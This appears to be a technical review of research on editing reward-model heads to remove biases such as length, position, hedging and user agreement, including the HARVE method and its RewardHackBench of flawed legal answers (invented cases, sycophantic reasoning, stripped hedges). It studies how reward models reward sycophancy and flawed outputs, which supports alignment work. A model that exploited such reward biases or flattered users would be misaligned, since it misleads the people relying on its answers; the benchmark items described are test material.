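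Fein and colleagues chose a margin of 5 points on *RewardBench 2* because that was about the spread among the top five models on the benchmark's leaderboard. An edit could therefore take the best model down to about fifth place and still pass. For Skywork-Llama-8B, a loss of 5 points would raise the error rate from 10.6% to 15.6%, an increase of nearly half. Mean accuracy over the five models they edited was 70.1% before the edit and 69.3% after removing the length, position and uncertainty directions together, and the test against this margin gave a p-value below 0.001. One appendix table also includes the confidence directions in this combined edit, but another leaves them out.

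The actual losses were smaller than this, as the accuracies for each model show.

| Reward model | Unedited | Length | Position | Uncertainty | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 26.4 | 24.2 | 24.3 | 24.2 | 25.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 69.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 | 69.9 | 68.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 85.4 | 85.4 | 85.3 | 86.0 | 85.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 79.8 | 77.9 | 79.1 | 79.6 | 77.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 89.4 | 89.5 | 89.4 | 89.3 | 88.9 |

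DeBERTa's row provides almost no evidence that the edits are safe. Guessing would score about 25%, so the model has hardly any accuracy to lose, and a random scorer would probably pass as non-inferior to it. Across the other four models, the edits lower mean accuracy from 81.1% to 80.1%. AllenAI's model loses the most, 1.9 points, and removing length alone causes all of that loss. The claim that the edits did no large damage to overall accuracy holds for these four newer models, but AllenAI's model would almost certainly fail a non-inferiority test with a 2-point margin.

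An average over questions can hide damage too. The uncertainty edit left the reported mean at 70.1% but changed whether the correct response beat its strongest rival in 257 cases, so it must have broken roughly as many rankings as it fixed. GPT-5.1 rated the new winners' expressed uncertainty at 3.29 out of 10 on average, against 2.40 for the old winners, so the direction had some of its intended effect outside the questions used to estimate it. But if the broken rankings were concentrated in one kind of question, the mean would not show it. With five equally common kinds, a 20-point fall in accuracy on one would lower the overall figure by only 4 points.

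Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the margin, the gap between the scores of correct and incorrect responses. The combined edit reduced the average margin from 10.7 to 5.5 in Skywork-Qwen-8B, and from 20.2 to 5.0 in another Skywork model. Fein and colleagues see the smaller margins as a sign of successful debiasing, but projection at α = 1 shortens w, so the margins would probably shrink even if the removed directions were useful.

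The change in scale matters when a developer trains a second model on the scores. Such training usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the original model, and dividing every score by 4 has the same effect as multiplying that penalty by 4. This follows from a formula in *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how removing one bias can shift optimisation onto another.

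### Choosing the best of 64 responses

When developers use a reward model to pick the best of many responses, length bias affects the choice only if the score correlates with length among the responses to the same prompt. Fein and colleagues had a small language model write 64 solutions to each GSM8K question, estimated a length direction on 512 questions, and tested projecting it out on 807 others. The mean absolute correlation between score and length within a question fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the accuracy of the selected solutions rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

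DeBERTa, the only model with a strong bias on this material, accounts for the whole gain in accuracy. Its correlation went from 0.297 to −0.005 and its accuracy from 32.8% to 36.4%, or about 29 more questions. In the other four models, the mean absolute correlation was only 0.020 before the edit, and mean accuracy stayed at about 69.4%. According to the paper's text, the correlation moved towards zero in all five models, but in Skywork-Qwen-8B it went from −0.005 to −0.008.

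They repeated the test on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, with a new direction that contrasted the two longest with the two shortest of 64 responses to each prompt. These responses differ in content as well as length, so the direction probably captures more than length. The edit reduced the mean absolute correlation between score and length within a prompt from 0.10 to 0.04. An automatic judge, with a statistical adjustment for length, then compared the edited models' selections with the originals'. The edited models' selections won 54.4% of the time for DeBERTa and between 51.5% and 51.8% for the Skywork models, but only 46.2% for AllenAI's model, even though the edit had moved that model's correlation closer to zero, from −0.061 to −0.011.

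*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) corrects for length without changing the reward model. It fits a smooth curve to scores against length and subtracts the curve's value from each score, which raised performance on the original RewardBench by an average of 3.11 points over 33 reward models. In Fein and colleagues' comparison on AlpacaEval, this correction reduced the correlation between score and length across all responses from 0.316 to 0.037, but the average correlation within prompts was 0.116, slightly higher than with no correction. A single curve mixes two effects: longer responses to the same prompt may score higher, and prompts that call for long responses may get higher scores overall. Only the first affects which of the 64 responses wins.

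### The failed edit for user agreement

The user-agreement direction was the one that Fein and colleagues could not remove without side effects. It comes from prompts in which the user proposes an answer, and it points from responses that give a different answer to responses that repeat the user's.

They measured two rates. The first is how often a wrong proposal from the user makes the reward model favour the wrong answer, among questions it ranks correctly when the user proposes nothing. The second is how often a correct proposal makes it favour the right answer, among questions it otherwise gets wrong. The table shows each rate as a percentage, averaged over four sets of questions.

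| Reward model | Misled by a wrong user | Helped by a right user |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67.3 → 64.4 | 43.5 → 29.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 45.6 → 34.8 | 47.3 → 25.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25.8 → 18.3 | 43.6 → 25.7 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 51.9 → 50.1 | 81.8 → 28.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 29.3 → 24.5 | 39.2 → 26.5 |

In every model, the edit removed more useful agreement than harmful agreement. This is clearest in AllenAI's model, which lost 54 points on the measure of useful agreement and improved by only 2 on the measure of harmful agreement. On GSM8K, wrong users misled it more often after the edit (88.7%) than before (75.6%).

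Part of this trade-off comes from the test itself. If the user's opinion had no effect on the scores, the reward model would keep its right answers in the first group and its wrong answers in the second. Both rates would then be close to zero, so a perfectly neutral readout would do badly on the second. To keep the second rate high, the user's opinion has to change the model's ranking on questions where that ranking is wrong. It can do this without also overturning correct rankings only if the hidden state contains information about which rankings are wrong. But the edit also failed at the simpler goal of neutrality, since wrong users still misled the models in 18% to 64% of cases.

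An earlier success in reducing sycophancy contradicts this less than it seems to. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a linear classifier on a reward model's activations to detect sycophancy, and subtracted a multiple of its output from the score. For each of 300 poems, they then selected the highest-scoring of up to 32 pieces of feedback. Choosing from more candidates made the feedback depend more on whether the user liked the poem under the original score, but less under the penalised score. However, no opinion of a poem counts as correct in this test, so it could not have detected a loss of justified agreement.

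### Which biases yield to a linear edit

From these results, Fein and colleagues distinguish "low-complexity" biases (length, uncertainty and position), which a linear edit can reduce, from "high-complexity" biases (user agreement and writing style), which are hard to reduce this way. The writing-style bias means that scores vary with how typical a response is of a particular language model. For example, all five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.37.

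They looked for independent evidence with one round of iterative nullspace projection, using logistic regression on the final hidden states. They measured how well the classifier separated the two groups by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random member of one group above a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The ranges below cover the five reward models.

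| Property | AUC before removal | AUC after removing one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Position | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Uncertainty | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Writing style | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |
| Agreement with wrong or right users | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |

This only partly supports the division between simple and resistant biases. One direction accounted for nearly all the linear signal for uncertainty and position, as expected for simple biases. But the same was true of writing style, which had less linear signal left after that direction was removed than length did. On this test alone, style would count as a simple bias. The case for calling it resistant rests more on the argument that style depends on the prompt and is mixed up with content.

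For agreement, however, the classifier had to distinguish agreement with wrong users from agreement with right ones, and in most of the models it did little better than chance. If the final hidden state barely distinguishes the two, no edit of the readout can suppress one without suppressing the other. The classifier's result is better evidence of this limit than the failed edit, which tried only one direction.

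The distinction may still exist earlier in the network. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) estimated separate directions for the two kinds of agreement in Qwen3-30B-Instruct, a text-generating model. The cosine between them fell from about 0.99 in the early layers to 0.07 by layer 25, then rose partway back from layer 30. Adding the direction for wrong agreement in the middle layers made the model agree with wrong users more often and left its agreement with right users largely unchanged. The study used only questions the model could answer on its own, where the two kinds of agreement are easiest to tell apart. The results suggest trying a projection in the middle layers of a reward model, but that would no longer be an edit of the linear readout.

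### How far concept directions align with the reward head

Fein and colleagues measured how the scores changed, but not how much of w lay along each direction. In April 2026, Nadaf reported that amount for six concepts in two other reward models, an earlier Skywork model and ArmoRM. He also added multiples of each direction to the hidden state and recorded how much the Skywork score rose per unit.

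| Concept | Cosine with w, Skywork | Rise in Skywork score per unit | Cosine with w, ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 0.074 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | −0.052 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 0.080 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 0.047 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 0.062 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 0.080 |

In the Skywork model, the agreement direction accounts for 11.6% of w's squared length, compared with about 0.02% for a random direction in 4,096 dimensions. Adding any vector just before a linear readout changes the score in a straight line, with a slope equal to the length of w times the cosine. Nadaf, however, takes the nearly straight lines he found when adding more of each direction as a strong sign that the model represents the concepts linearly. Dividing each slope in the table by its cosine gives between 2.8 and 2.95, as expected from a linear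 readout, so the slopes add little information beyond the cosines.

Confidence and hedging should be close to opposites, yet both have positive cosines with w, which suggests that the directions share something unrelated to the concepts. Helpfulness aligns with w nearly as well as agreement does, so removing all six directions would also remove reward for helpfulness, which the developer wants to keep. ArmoRM could still have these biases despite its small cosines, because Nadaf compared the directions with the average of its 19 weight vectors, and opposite preferences can cancel in an average.

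The Skywork model's scores on paired answers also did not match the alignment with w. The model scored the longer, more confident and more flattering answers lower, although w aligns positively with verbosity, confidence and agreement. The mismatch may be chance, since there were only two or three pairs for each property. It could also be real, because the cosine between w and v gives the effect of moving along v alone, while two actual answers differ in many other directions.

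Nadaf proposes subtracting the agreement component from w as a next step and asks whether a model trained on the edited scores would also lose the preference. He did not run the experiment.

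## June 2026: editing the reward head against several failure patterns at once

Nadaf only proposed subtracting a component from the reward head. In June 2026, Liu and colleagues made this kind of edit in eight public reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, removing three or four directions at once from each. Their method, *HARVE*, targets flaws in legal and compliance answers, such as invented court cases. They built a new benchmark because existing ones mostly covered more general flaws.

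### The benchmark

RewardHackBench contains 1,203 pairs of responses, each with a sound ("gold") and a flawed ("hacked") response to the same prompt. For 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance, two New York attorneys drafted or revised the questions and sound responses using existing legal benchmarks and examples written by language models. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each sound response to introduce one kind of flaw while keeping the length and structure, and three law students reviewed the results under attorney supervision. The other 419 pairs come from LLMBar, an older test of whether evaluators can tell which response follows an instruction.

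| Category | Subcategory | What the flawed response does | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface mimicry | Made-up sources | Cites invented cases | 89 |
| | Legalese padding | Restates the sound answer in heavier jargon | 99 |
| | Citation inflation | Adds citations that don't support the point | 96 |
| Broken reasoning | Missing elements | Leaves out one part of a legal test | 100 |
| | Burden inversion | Puts the burden of proof on the wrong party | 100 |
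| Sycophancy | User-aligned reasoning | Bends the reasoning towards the outcome the user wants | 100 |
| | Safety disclaimers | Replaces the answer with legal disclaimers | 100 |
| | Hedge stripping | Drops words like "likely" and presents conclusions as certain | 100 |
| Off-topic | Neighbour drift | Answers a similar but different prompt | 134 |
| | Instruction drift | Follows an altered instruction | 92 |
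| Style over substance | Confident errors | Sounds fluent but gets facts wrong | 47 |
| | Subtle errors | Hides substantive flaws under polished writing | 100 |
| | Crafted distractors | Reads well but fails the instruction | 46 |

Burden inversion is a more serious flaw than legalese padding because it misstates the law, while padding only makes the same legal conclusion harder to read.

In the example pair for made-up sources, a tenant has withheld rent over mould and poor heating, and the landlord has filed for eviction. Both responses give the same main defences, including retaliatory eviction and the landlord's duty to keep the home habitable. The flawed response supports the habitability defence with *Garcia v. Evergreen Props.*, a supposed Pennsylvania case, and cites the California Civil Code, although the question mentions neither state.

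The sound response also tells the tenant to file a timely response with the court, attend hearings and seek legal aid. The flawed one leaves all of this out, even though the question asked for procedural steps. A direction estimated from pairs like this would partly represent incomplete advice.

The rewriting could cause a similar problem. GPT-5-mini drafted all the flawed legal responses, and the review process called for edits only where a pair fell short, so the directions may partly represent traces of the model's rewriting. The test pairs come from the same process, so an edit to the reward head that only penalised those traces would also do well on the test. Three months later, in *BiasReducer*, Liu and colleagues reserved a separate coordinate for changes common to all rewrites, to keep those changes out of the named concepts.

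On average, the flawed legal responses have 1% more words than the sound ones. But reward models process tokens, and in the training pairs for citation inflation, the flawed responses averaged 28 to 43 more tokens, depending on the model. This is presumably because a case reference splits into many tokens.

Liu and colleagues divided the legal pairs into 157 for estimating directions, 79 for choosing the edit strength and 548 for testing, with each subcategory split in about the same proportions. They added all the LLMBar pairs to the test set, bringing it to 967 pairs. Before any edit, the eight models ranked between 67.5% and 84.1% of the test pairs correctly. Accuracy was much lower in some subcategories. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B preferred the sound response in only 21.4% of the hedge-stripping pairs, which fits the finding by Fein and colleagues that reward models penalise hedging.

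### From misranked pairs to an edited head

The procedure for each reward model has five steps:

1. Score the training pairs and choose the three or four legal subcategories with the lowest gold-preference rates as targets.
2. Within each target, keep only the "fooled" pairs, where the model scores the flawed response above the sound one.
3. Average the hidden state of the flawed response minus that of the sound response over these pairs, and scale the result to length 1. This gives one direction v_k per target.
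4. Stack the directions as columns, compute the SVD, and keep every basis vector whose singular value exceeds 10⁻⁶. These vectors give the projection matrix P.
5. Replace w with w − αPw.

The targets overlapped heavily across the eight models. Missing elements and hedge stripping were targets for all eight, citation inflation was a target for seven, and burden inversion was a target for none.

Each subcategory has only 18 to 20 training pairs, and the filter in step 2 leaves about nine on average and sometimes only three. A whole edit uses 21 to 48 pairs. To see why the number of pairs matters, suppose the difference within each pair is a shared shift of length 1 plus an individual part of length 3 in a random direction at right angles to it. The average of 20 such differences would have a cosine of about 0.83 with the shared shift. With three, the cosine would be only 0.50, and three-quarters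 of the average's squared length would be noise.

### Results on the target subcategories

The fine-tuning baselines trained each model on the 157 legal training pairs and either three or five general preference pairs for each legal pair. The table gives the percentage of target test pairs that each version ranked correctly. The last column gives the edited head's response to each removed direction as a multiple of the original head's response.

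| Reward model | Unedited | Fine-tuned 3:1 | Fine-tuned 5:1 | *HARVE* | α | Response after edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3, 0.6B | 53.2 | 58.4 | 58.4 | 85.5 | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| InternLM2, 1.8B | 58.9 | 61.1 | 62.5 | 78.9 | 1.10 | −0.10 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2, 3B | 46.5 | 50.6 | 54.3 | 82.9 | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2, 3B | 75.1 | 76.2 | 76.9 | 92.4 | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| RM-Mistral, 7B | 67.9 | 84.1 | 84.5 | 90.3 | 2.50 | −1.50 |
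| FsfairX-LLaMA3, 8B | 57.5 | 67.6 | 71.5 | 87.0 | 1.75 | −0.75 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1, 8B | 65.9 | 72.5 | 73.6 | 84.4 | 1.10 | −0.10 |
| InternLM2, 20B | 73.2 | 73.6 | 75.4 | 88.4 | 1.60 | −0.60 |

The edit beat both baselines in every model. According to these figures, it gained an average of 24.0 points over the unedited model (range 15.2 to 36.4) and 16.6 over the better baseline. The paper's text gives averages of 21.1 and 13.7 and a range of 10.5 to 32.3. For Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B, it gives a gain of 10.5 points where the table gives 18.5. Both averages in the text are 2.9 points lower, so the text may describe an earlier set of *HARVE* results compared with the same baselines.

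The improvement is large with either set of figures. Each model has between 207 and 280 target test pairs, so even the smallest gain in the table, for InternLM2-20B, is about 42 more correct rankings out of 276. Regression to the mean does not explain the improvement, because Liu and colleagues chose the targets on the training pairs and measured both the unedited and edited models on separate pairs.

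The comparison with fine-tuning is less convincing. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the full weights, with a low learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. With batches of 16 pairs and three passes through the data, the 3:1 version received only about 118 updates and the 5:1 version about 177. The 5:1 version did at least as well in all eight models, even though legal pairs made up a smaller share of its data, probably because it received more training. Training it for longer might have improved the results further.

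The fine-tuned model also had to learn from all eight legal subcategories, while the edit concentrated on the three or four used to compute the target score. Liu and colleagues froze the reward head during fine-tuning. They did not test the closest alternative to their edit, which would be to retrain w alone on the same pairs with a penalty for moving far from its original value.

### Why every selected strength exceeds 1

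Each v_k lies inside the removed subspace, so Pv_k = v_k and

w′·v_k = w·v_k − α(w·Pv_k) = (1 − α)(w·v_k)

At α = 1 the edited head is neutral along every v_k. The method defines v_k as the direction of the average difference between the flawed and sound responses in the fooled training pairs, so the average margin of these pairs becomes zero. But a correct ranking needs a positive margin, and the benchmark counts ties as failures. Unless every margin is exactly zero, some fooled pairs will still have negative margins at α = 1.

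For example, take w = (3, 1, 2) and two fooled pairs, with differences (flawed minus sound) of (1, 0.5, 0.5) and (1, −0.5, −0.5). Their average is v = (1, 0, 0). The flawed response leads by 4.5 in the first pair and 1.5 in the second, and the edit reduces each lead by 3α. At α = 1 the leads are 1.5 and −1.5, so the edit corrects only the second pair. Correcting both requires α above 1.5, which makes the head's weight on the first axis less than −1.5.

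New fooled pairs can require an even larger α, because the estimated subspace may account for only part of their average lead, especially if it was estimated from only a few pairs. If the subspace accounts for 60% of that lead, the edit at α = 1 leaves the other 40%, and α has to reach 1/0.6, or about 1.67, before the average lead is zero.

The selected strengths therefore make the heads penalise the patterns they used to reward. The reversal is slight at a strength of 1.10, but at 2.50, RM-Mistral's penalty is 1.5 times as large as the original reward. All eight heads now lower the score for movement along the hedge-stripping direction. That makes sense for legal answers whose caveats were appropriate, but could be a mistake for questions with definite answers.

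Agreement with the user poses a similar problem. User-aligned reasoning was a target for InternLM2-1.8B and RM-Mistral, and in these pairs the response that suits the user is always the flawed one. Penalising all agreement would therefore raise the target score. The agreement edit by Fein and colleagues failed partly because it also removed agreement with users who were right, a case these pairs don't include.

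How much an edit changes the head depends on both α and how much of w lies in the removed subspace. If little of w lies there, each increase in α changes the scores less, so both the benefit and the damage should tend to appear at higher values of α. RM-Mistral and FsfairX have the highest strengths, 2.50 and 1.75, and the lowest average cosines between w and the removed directions, about 0.10 and 0.11. The two models with α = 1.10 have the highest average cosines, 0.52 for InternLM2-1.8B and 0.29 for Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B.

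Liu and colleagues tried values of the strength α from 0 to 3. Of the 79 pairs reserved for choosing α, only about 30 to 40 belong to any one model's targets, so each pair shifts the target score by around 3 points. They looked for a value that improved the target score without losing too much on RM-Bench, a benchmark covering chat, code, mathematics and safety, but set no numerical limit on the loss. Because they used RM-Bench to choose α, the edited models' results on it are not out of sample, although an appendix describes them that way. In *BiasReducer*, Liu and colleagues used a clearer rule that allowed preference accuracy on separate validation data to fall by at most 2 points.

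### What filtering for fooled pairs builds in

To justify step 2, Liu and colleagues compared directions estimated from fooled pairs with those estimated from all training pairs. The average cosine with w was 0.24 for the fooled pairs and −0.05 for all pairs. They concluded that fooled pairs better isolate what the model rewards when it scores the flawed response higher.

But part of the increase comes from how the pairs were selected, as it did for the missing-elements direction in Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B. The filter keeps only pairs for which w·(h_flawed − h_sound) is positive, so the average of this value over those pairs is positive too.

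The cosine that selection alone would produce depends on how much the pairs vary along w. Suppose the differences are pure noise, normally distributed around zero, and variation along w is independent of the rest. The pairs that pass the filter then average about 0.8 standard deviations along w. The average of nine such differences in 4,096 dimensions has a cosine with w of about 0.04 if the variance is spread evenly over all directions. If 1% of the total variance lies along w, the cosine is about 0.23, almost the reported figure.

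A trained reward head probably responds to directions in which hidden states vary more than average, so 1% is plausible, but the true share is unknown. Applying the same filter to ordinary preference pairs would show how much of the 0.24 comes from selection.

The results for individual subcategories fit this explanation. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B misranked all 20 hedge-stripping pairs, so the filter removed nothing and the cosine stayed at 0.33. InternLM2-20B misranked three of 20 legalese-padding pairs, and keeping just those three moved the cosine from −0.50 to 0.32.

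In 17 of the 31 cases, the cosine was negative before filtering, meaning that the model on average scored the flawed responses lower. Projecting out those unfiltered directions with α above 1 would have turned a useful penalty into a reward, so the method needs something like the filter. But the filtered direction includes both the flaw and whatever else made the model misjudge those pairs. For safety disclaimers in InternLM2-1.8B, the cosine was −0.54 with all 20 pairs and 0.28 with only the eight the model misjudged. If disclaimers moved the hidden state in one consistent direction, the two estimates should roughly agree.

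This also makes small samples more harmful. Noise in a random direction usually has little effect on w, but the filter tends to select pairs whose noise points along w. With three pairs, the edit may remove weight from features that those three responses happened to share with good answers.

InternLM2-1.8B is the most extreme case. The paper reports the cosine between w and the direction for user-aligned reasoning as 0.68 in one table and 0.70 in another, so this direction accounts for 46% to 48% of w's squared length. A random direction in the model's 2,048 dimensions would account for about 0.05% on average. A direction so close to w may represent high-scoring responses in general more than it represents pleasing the user. Removing it along with three others still raised accuracy on the target test pairs by 20 points, but that result doesn't show what else the direction contributed to the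 reward.

The held-out gains are better evidence for the fooled directions than the rise in cosine is, because the selection doesn't guarantee those gains. However, Liu and colleagues did not report target accuracy for an edit based on all the training pairs, so we don't know how much of the gain comes from the filter.

### Separating style from the rest

Liu and colleagues also asked whether the removed directions mainly represented presentation. They contrasted the hidden states of the longest and shortest quarters of the sound responses from non-target subcategories. They call the result a style direction because longer answers also tend to be more elaborate and use more complex vocabulary. Its cosine with the removed directions averaged 0.40.

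They argue that this direction represents more than length, because movement along it correlated on average only 0.20 with the difference in token count within a pair. But many of the pairs were closely matched in length, so there was little variation to correlate with. For made-up sources, where the flawed responses averaged 36 to 44 more tokens, the correlations were 0.60 and 0.74 in the two models that had this target. For citation inflation, which also added many tokens, they ranged from −0.13 to 0.55. Length may therefore matter more for some directions than the average suggests.

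They then split each removed direction into a part along the style direction and a remainder perpendicular to it. The table shows the change in target accuracy, in points, after removing the style direction, the remainder or the whole direction. The last column is the third change minus the sum of the first two.

| Reward model | Cosine with style | Style removed | Remainder removed | Whole removed | Excess |
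|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2, 20B | 0.17 | +0.4 | +8.3 | +8.7 | 0.0 |
| RM-Mistral, 7B | 0.20 | +3.5 | +5.1 | +13.0 | +4.3 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3, 8B | 0.27 | −2.1 | +7.7 | +13.8 | +8.2 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2, 3B | 0.44 | +1.1 | +6.9 | +10.9 | +2.9 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2, 3B | 0.46 | +8.6 | +2.8 | +27.3 | +15.9 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3, 0.6B | 0.51 | −4.0 | +6.0 | +27.9 | +25.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1, 8B | 0.52 | +1.4 | +1.8 | +12.2 | +9.1 |
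| InternLM2, 1.8B | 0.65 | −15.4 | +3.9 | +19.6 | +31.1 |
| Mean | 0.40 | −0.81 | +5.32 | +16.67 | +12.2 |

Liu and colleagues call the joint effect "super-additive" and infer that reward hacking arises from directions that interact. But the excess can arise without any interaction inside the model. Write s for the style direction and u for the remainder scaled to length 1, so that v = as + bu with a² + b² = 1. Removing v at α = 1 subtracts

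(w·v)v = a²(w·s)s + b²(w·u)u + ab[(w·u)s + (w·s)u]

The first two terms are scaled-down versions of the separate edits. The bracket contains cross terms, which neither separate edit has. They adjust the weight on style according to how strongly the head uses the remainder, and vice versa.

Suppose that s = (1, 0), u = (0, 1), v = (0.6, 0.8) and w = (1, 3), and that in some pair the flawed response differs from the sound one by (1, 0.5).

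| Edit | Edited readout | Lead of the flawed response |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 3) | 2.5 |
| Remove s | (0, 3) | 1.5 |
| Remove u | (1, 0) | 1.0 |
| Remove v | (−0.8, 0.6) | −0.5 |
| Remove both s and u | (0, 0) | 0 |

Removing v corrects the ranking, but neither separate edit does. Removing v reduces the lead by 3.0, while the separate edits reduce it by 1.0 and 1.5, or 2.5 in total. The extra 0.5 comes from the cross terms, which leave the head with a negative weight on style. The only computation here is a dot product, so the two features cannot interact.

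Removing s and u together would be a fairer comparison with the separate edits. In a linear readout, the joint edit always changes the score by exactly the sum of the separate changes, here 2.5. Changes in the gold-preference rate might not add up, because a pair's ranking changes only when its margin crosses zero, and two reductions that are each too small to correct a ranking may correct it together. A joint gain in that rate larger than the sum of the separate gains is therefore not evidence of interaction. Features could still interact in earlier layers, but this experiment can't detect that.

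The cross terms contain the factor ab, which is close to zero when v has little overlap with style and grows until the cosine reaches about 0.71. If the cross terms cause the excess, it should tend to be larger in models with higher cosines. The rank correlation between cosine and excess is about 0.86, although there are only eight models and each row combines several directions. InternLM2-20B, which has the lowest cosine, has no excess.

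The negative average for removing style alone also depends heavily on InternLM2-1.8B, which lost 15.4 points while the other seven models gained 1.3 on average. In GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, removing style helped more than removing the remainder.

Removing the whole direction gained less than the main edit in every model, an average of 16.7 points compared with 24.0. Liu and colleagues do not state the value of α they used in this experiment. If it was 1, which would be consistent with the smaller gains, about 7 of the main edit's 24 points came from penalising the patterns instead of merely ignoring them.

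Finally, they conclude that reward hacking occupies a multidimensional subspace. The edit's success doesn't establish this, because removing the single direction of Pw would produce the same head. The singular values from step 4 would be more informative, but the paper does not report them. Those values would also need careful interpretation, because noise in directions estimated from a few pairs would make the directions look more distinct than they are.

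## Testing whether an edit leaves other categories unchanged

An edit to a reward head should raise accuracy on the target categories and leave accuracy on the others unchanged. For *HARVE*, between 687 and 760 of the 967 test pairs are non-target, depending on the model. Liu and colleagues write that accuracy on these pairs improved in all eight models, but their main results show that it rose in five and fell in three, with changes from −1.9 to +4.4 points and a mean of +1.0. Fine-tuning with five general pairs per legal pair raised non-target accuracy in all eight models, by 2.2 points on average.

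### What the non-target average hides

The non-target pairs consist of legal pairs from subcategories the edit did not target and general-purpose pairs, which are either off-topic or style over substance. The paper reports accuracy for the off-topic and style-over-substance pairs, so subtracting those two groups from the non-target total gives the change for the legal pairs. All changes below are in percentage points.

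| Reward model | α | All non-target | Legal non-target | Off-topic | Style over substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3, 0.6B | 1.25 | +4.4 | −2.5 | +16.8 | 0.0 |
| InternLM2, 1.8B | 1.10 | +1.2 | 0.0 | +3.1 | +0.5 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2, 3B | 1.25 | −0.4 | −0.4 | +1.3 | −2.6 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2, 3B | 1.25 | +1.0 | +1.8 | +1.3 | −0.5 |
| RM-Mistral, 7B | 2.50 | +4.2 | −5.9 | +18.1 | +2.1 |
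| FsfairX-LLaMA3, 8B | 1.75 | +0.9 | −4.4 | +8.8 | +1.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1, 8B | 1.10 | −1.6 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −4.7 |
| InternLM2, 20B | 1.60 | −1.9 | +1.1 | −3.1 | −4.7 |

RM-Mistral has one of the best non-target averages but the worst result on legal non-target pairs. After the edit, it ranked 41 more off-topic pairs correctly but 16 fewer legal ones. These legal pairs are the most closely related to the targets, so they are the first place to look for side effects.

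The claim that all eight models improved may come from the experiment that separated style from the rest of each direction. In that experiment, removing the whole directions raised non-target accuracy in every model, by 0.7 to 4.0 points. The experiment probably left out the general-purpose pairs, because its unedited accuracies are close to the averages over the legal non-target subcategories alone, and match them exactly for some models. RM-Mistral gained 2.6 points and FsfairX gained 2.1, yet in the main results these two models have the highest edit strengths and the largest legal losses. If the style experiment used α = 1, which the paper does not state, then those losses came from making the heads penalise the removed patterns rather than from making them neutral.

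### What the RM-Bench average hides

Liu and colleagues also tested the edited heads on *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), which has 1,327 prompts. Each correct and each wrong response is written in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. The "hard" comparisons pair a correct response with a wrong one in a more elaborate style. Each prompt has three hard comparisons, and the *HARVE* paper reports only these. The safety prompts are either harmful requests, which a good response refuses, or harmless requests that merely sound alarming, which a good response answers.

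| Reward model | Average | Chat | Code | Mathematics | Should refuse | Should answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3, 0.6B | +5.1 | +23.5 | −7.0 | +3.3 | +7.0 | +10.4 |
| InternLM2, 1.8B | −0.1 | −4.4 | +12.3 | −1.5 | −2.5 | −5.5 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2, 3B | +3.6 | +32.6 | +20.9 | −7.4 | +0.6 | −3.2 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2, 3B | +1.5 | +9.3 | −1.3 | +0.3 | +1.4 | +3.4 |
| RM-Mistral, 7B | +20.7 | +37.2 | +24.0 | +22.1 | +5.6 | +24.6 |
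| FsfairX-LLaMA3, 8B | +3.9 | +10.6 | +6.7 | +1.4 | +4.2 | +2.3 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1, 8B | +6.5 | +18.3 | +12.4 | +6.2 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| InternLM2, 20B | +1.1 | +6.2 | −0.3 | −0.9 | +0.2 | +7.4 |

The average across categories rose in seven models, but two of them lost about seven points in one category. Skywork-V2-Qwen3 fell from 44.2% to 37.1% on code, and GRM-Llama-3.2 fell from 36.2% to 28.9% on mathematics. Skywork-V2-Qwen3's average would therefore mislead a developer who wanted a reward model for a coding assistant. The mean change across models is +5.3 points with RM-Mistral and +3.1 without it, while the paper's introduction gives +2.4.

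Reporting only the hard comparisons can also make a bias towards plainer responses look like an improvement. A scorer that always picked the plainer response would get 100% on the hard comparisons and 0% on the "easy" ones, where the correct response is the more elaborate one. The directions that *HARVE* removes overlap with its style direction, and every selected strength is above 1. Some of the edited heads may therefore penalise elaboration, which would raise their accuracy on the hard comparisons without making them any better at distinguishing correct responses from incorrect ones.

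The gains were largest in chat, at 16.7 points on average, compared with 8.5 for code and 2.9 for mathematics. Formatted correct responses are about 11 times as long as concise ones in chat, compared with 1.3 times in code and 2.3 times in mathematics, so a penalty on elaboration could explain the large gain in chat. But the ratio is even higher for the safety prompts, at about 15, and the average gains on those were only 2.1 points for harmful requests, where accuracy was already high, and 5.0 for harmless ones. Accuracy on the easy comparisons, which are already part of the benchmark, would settle whether the edit penalizes elaboration. If hard accuracy rose by 30 points and easy accuracy fell by 30, the edit would have replaced one style bias with another.

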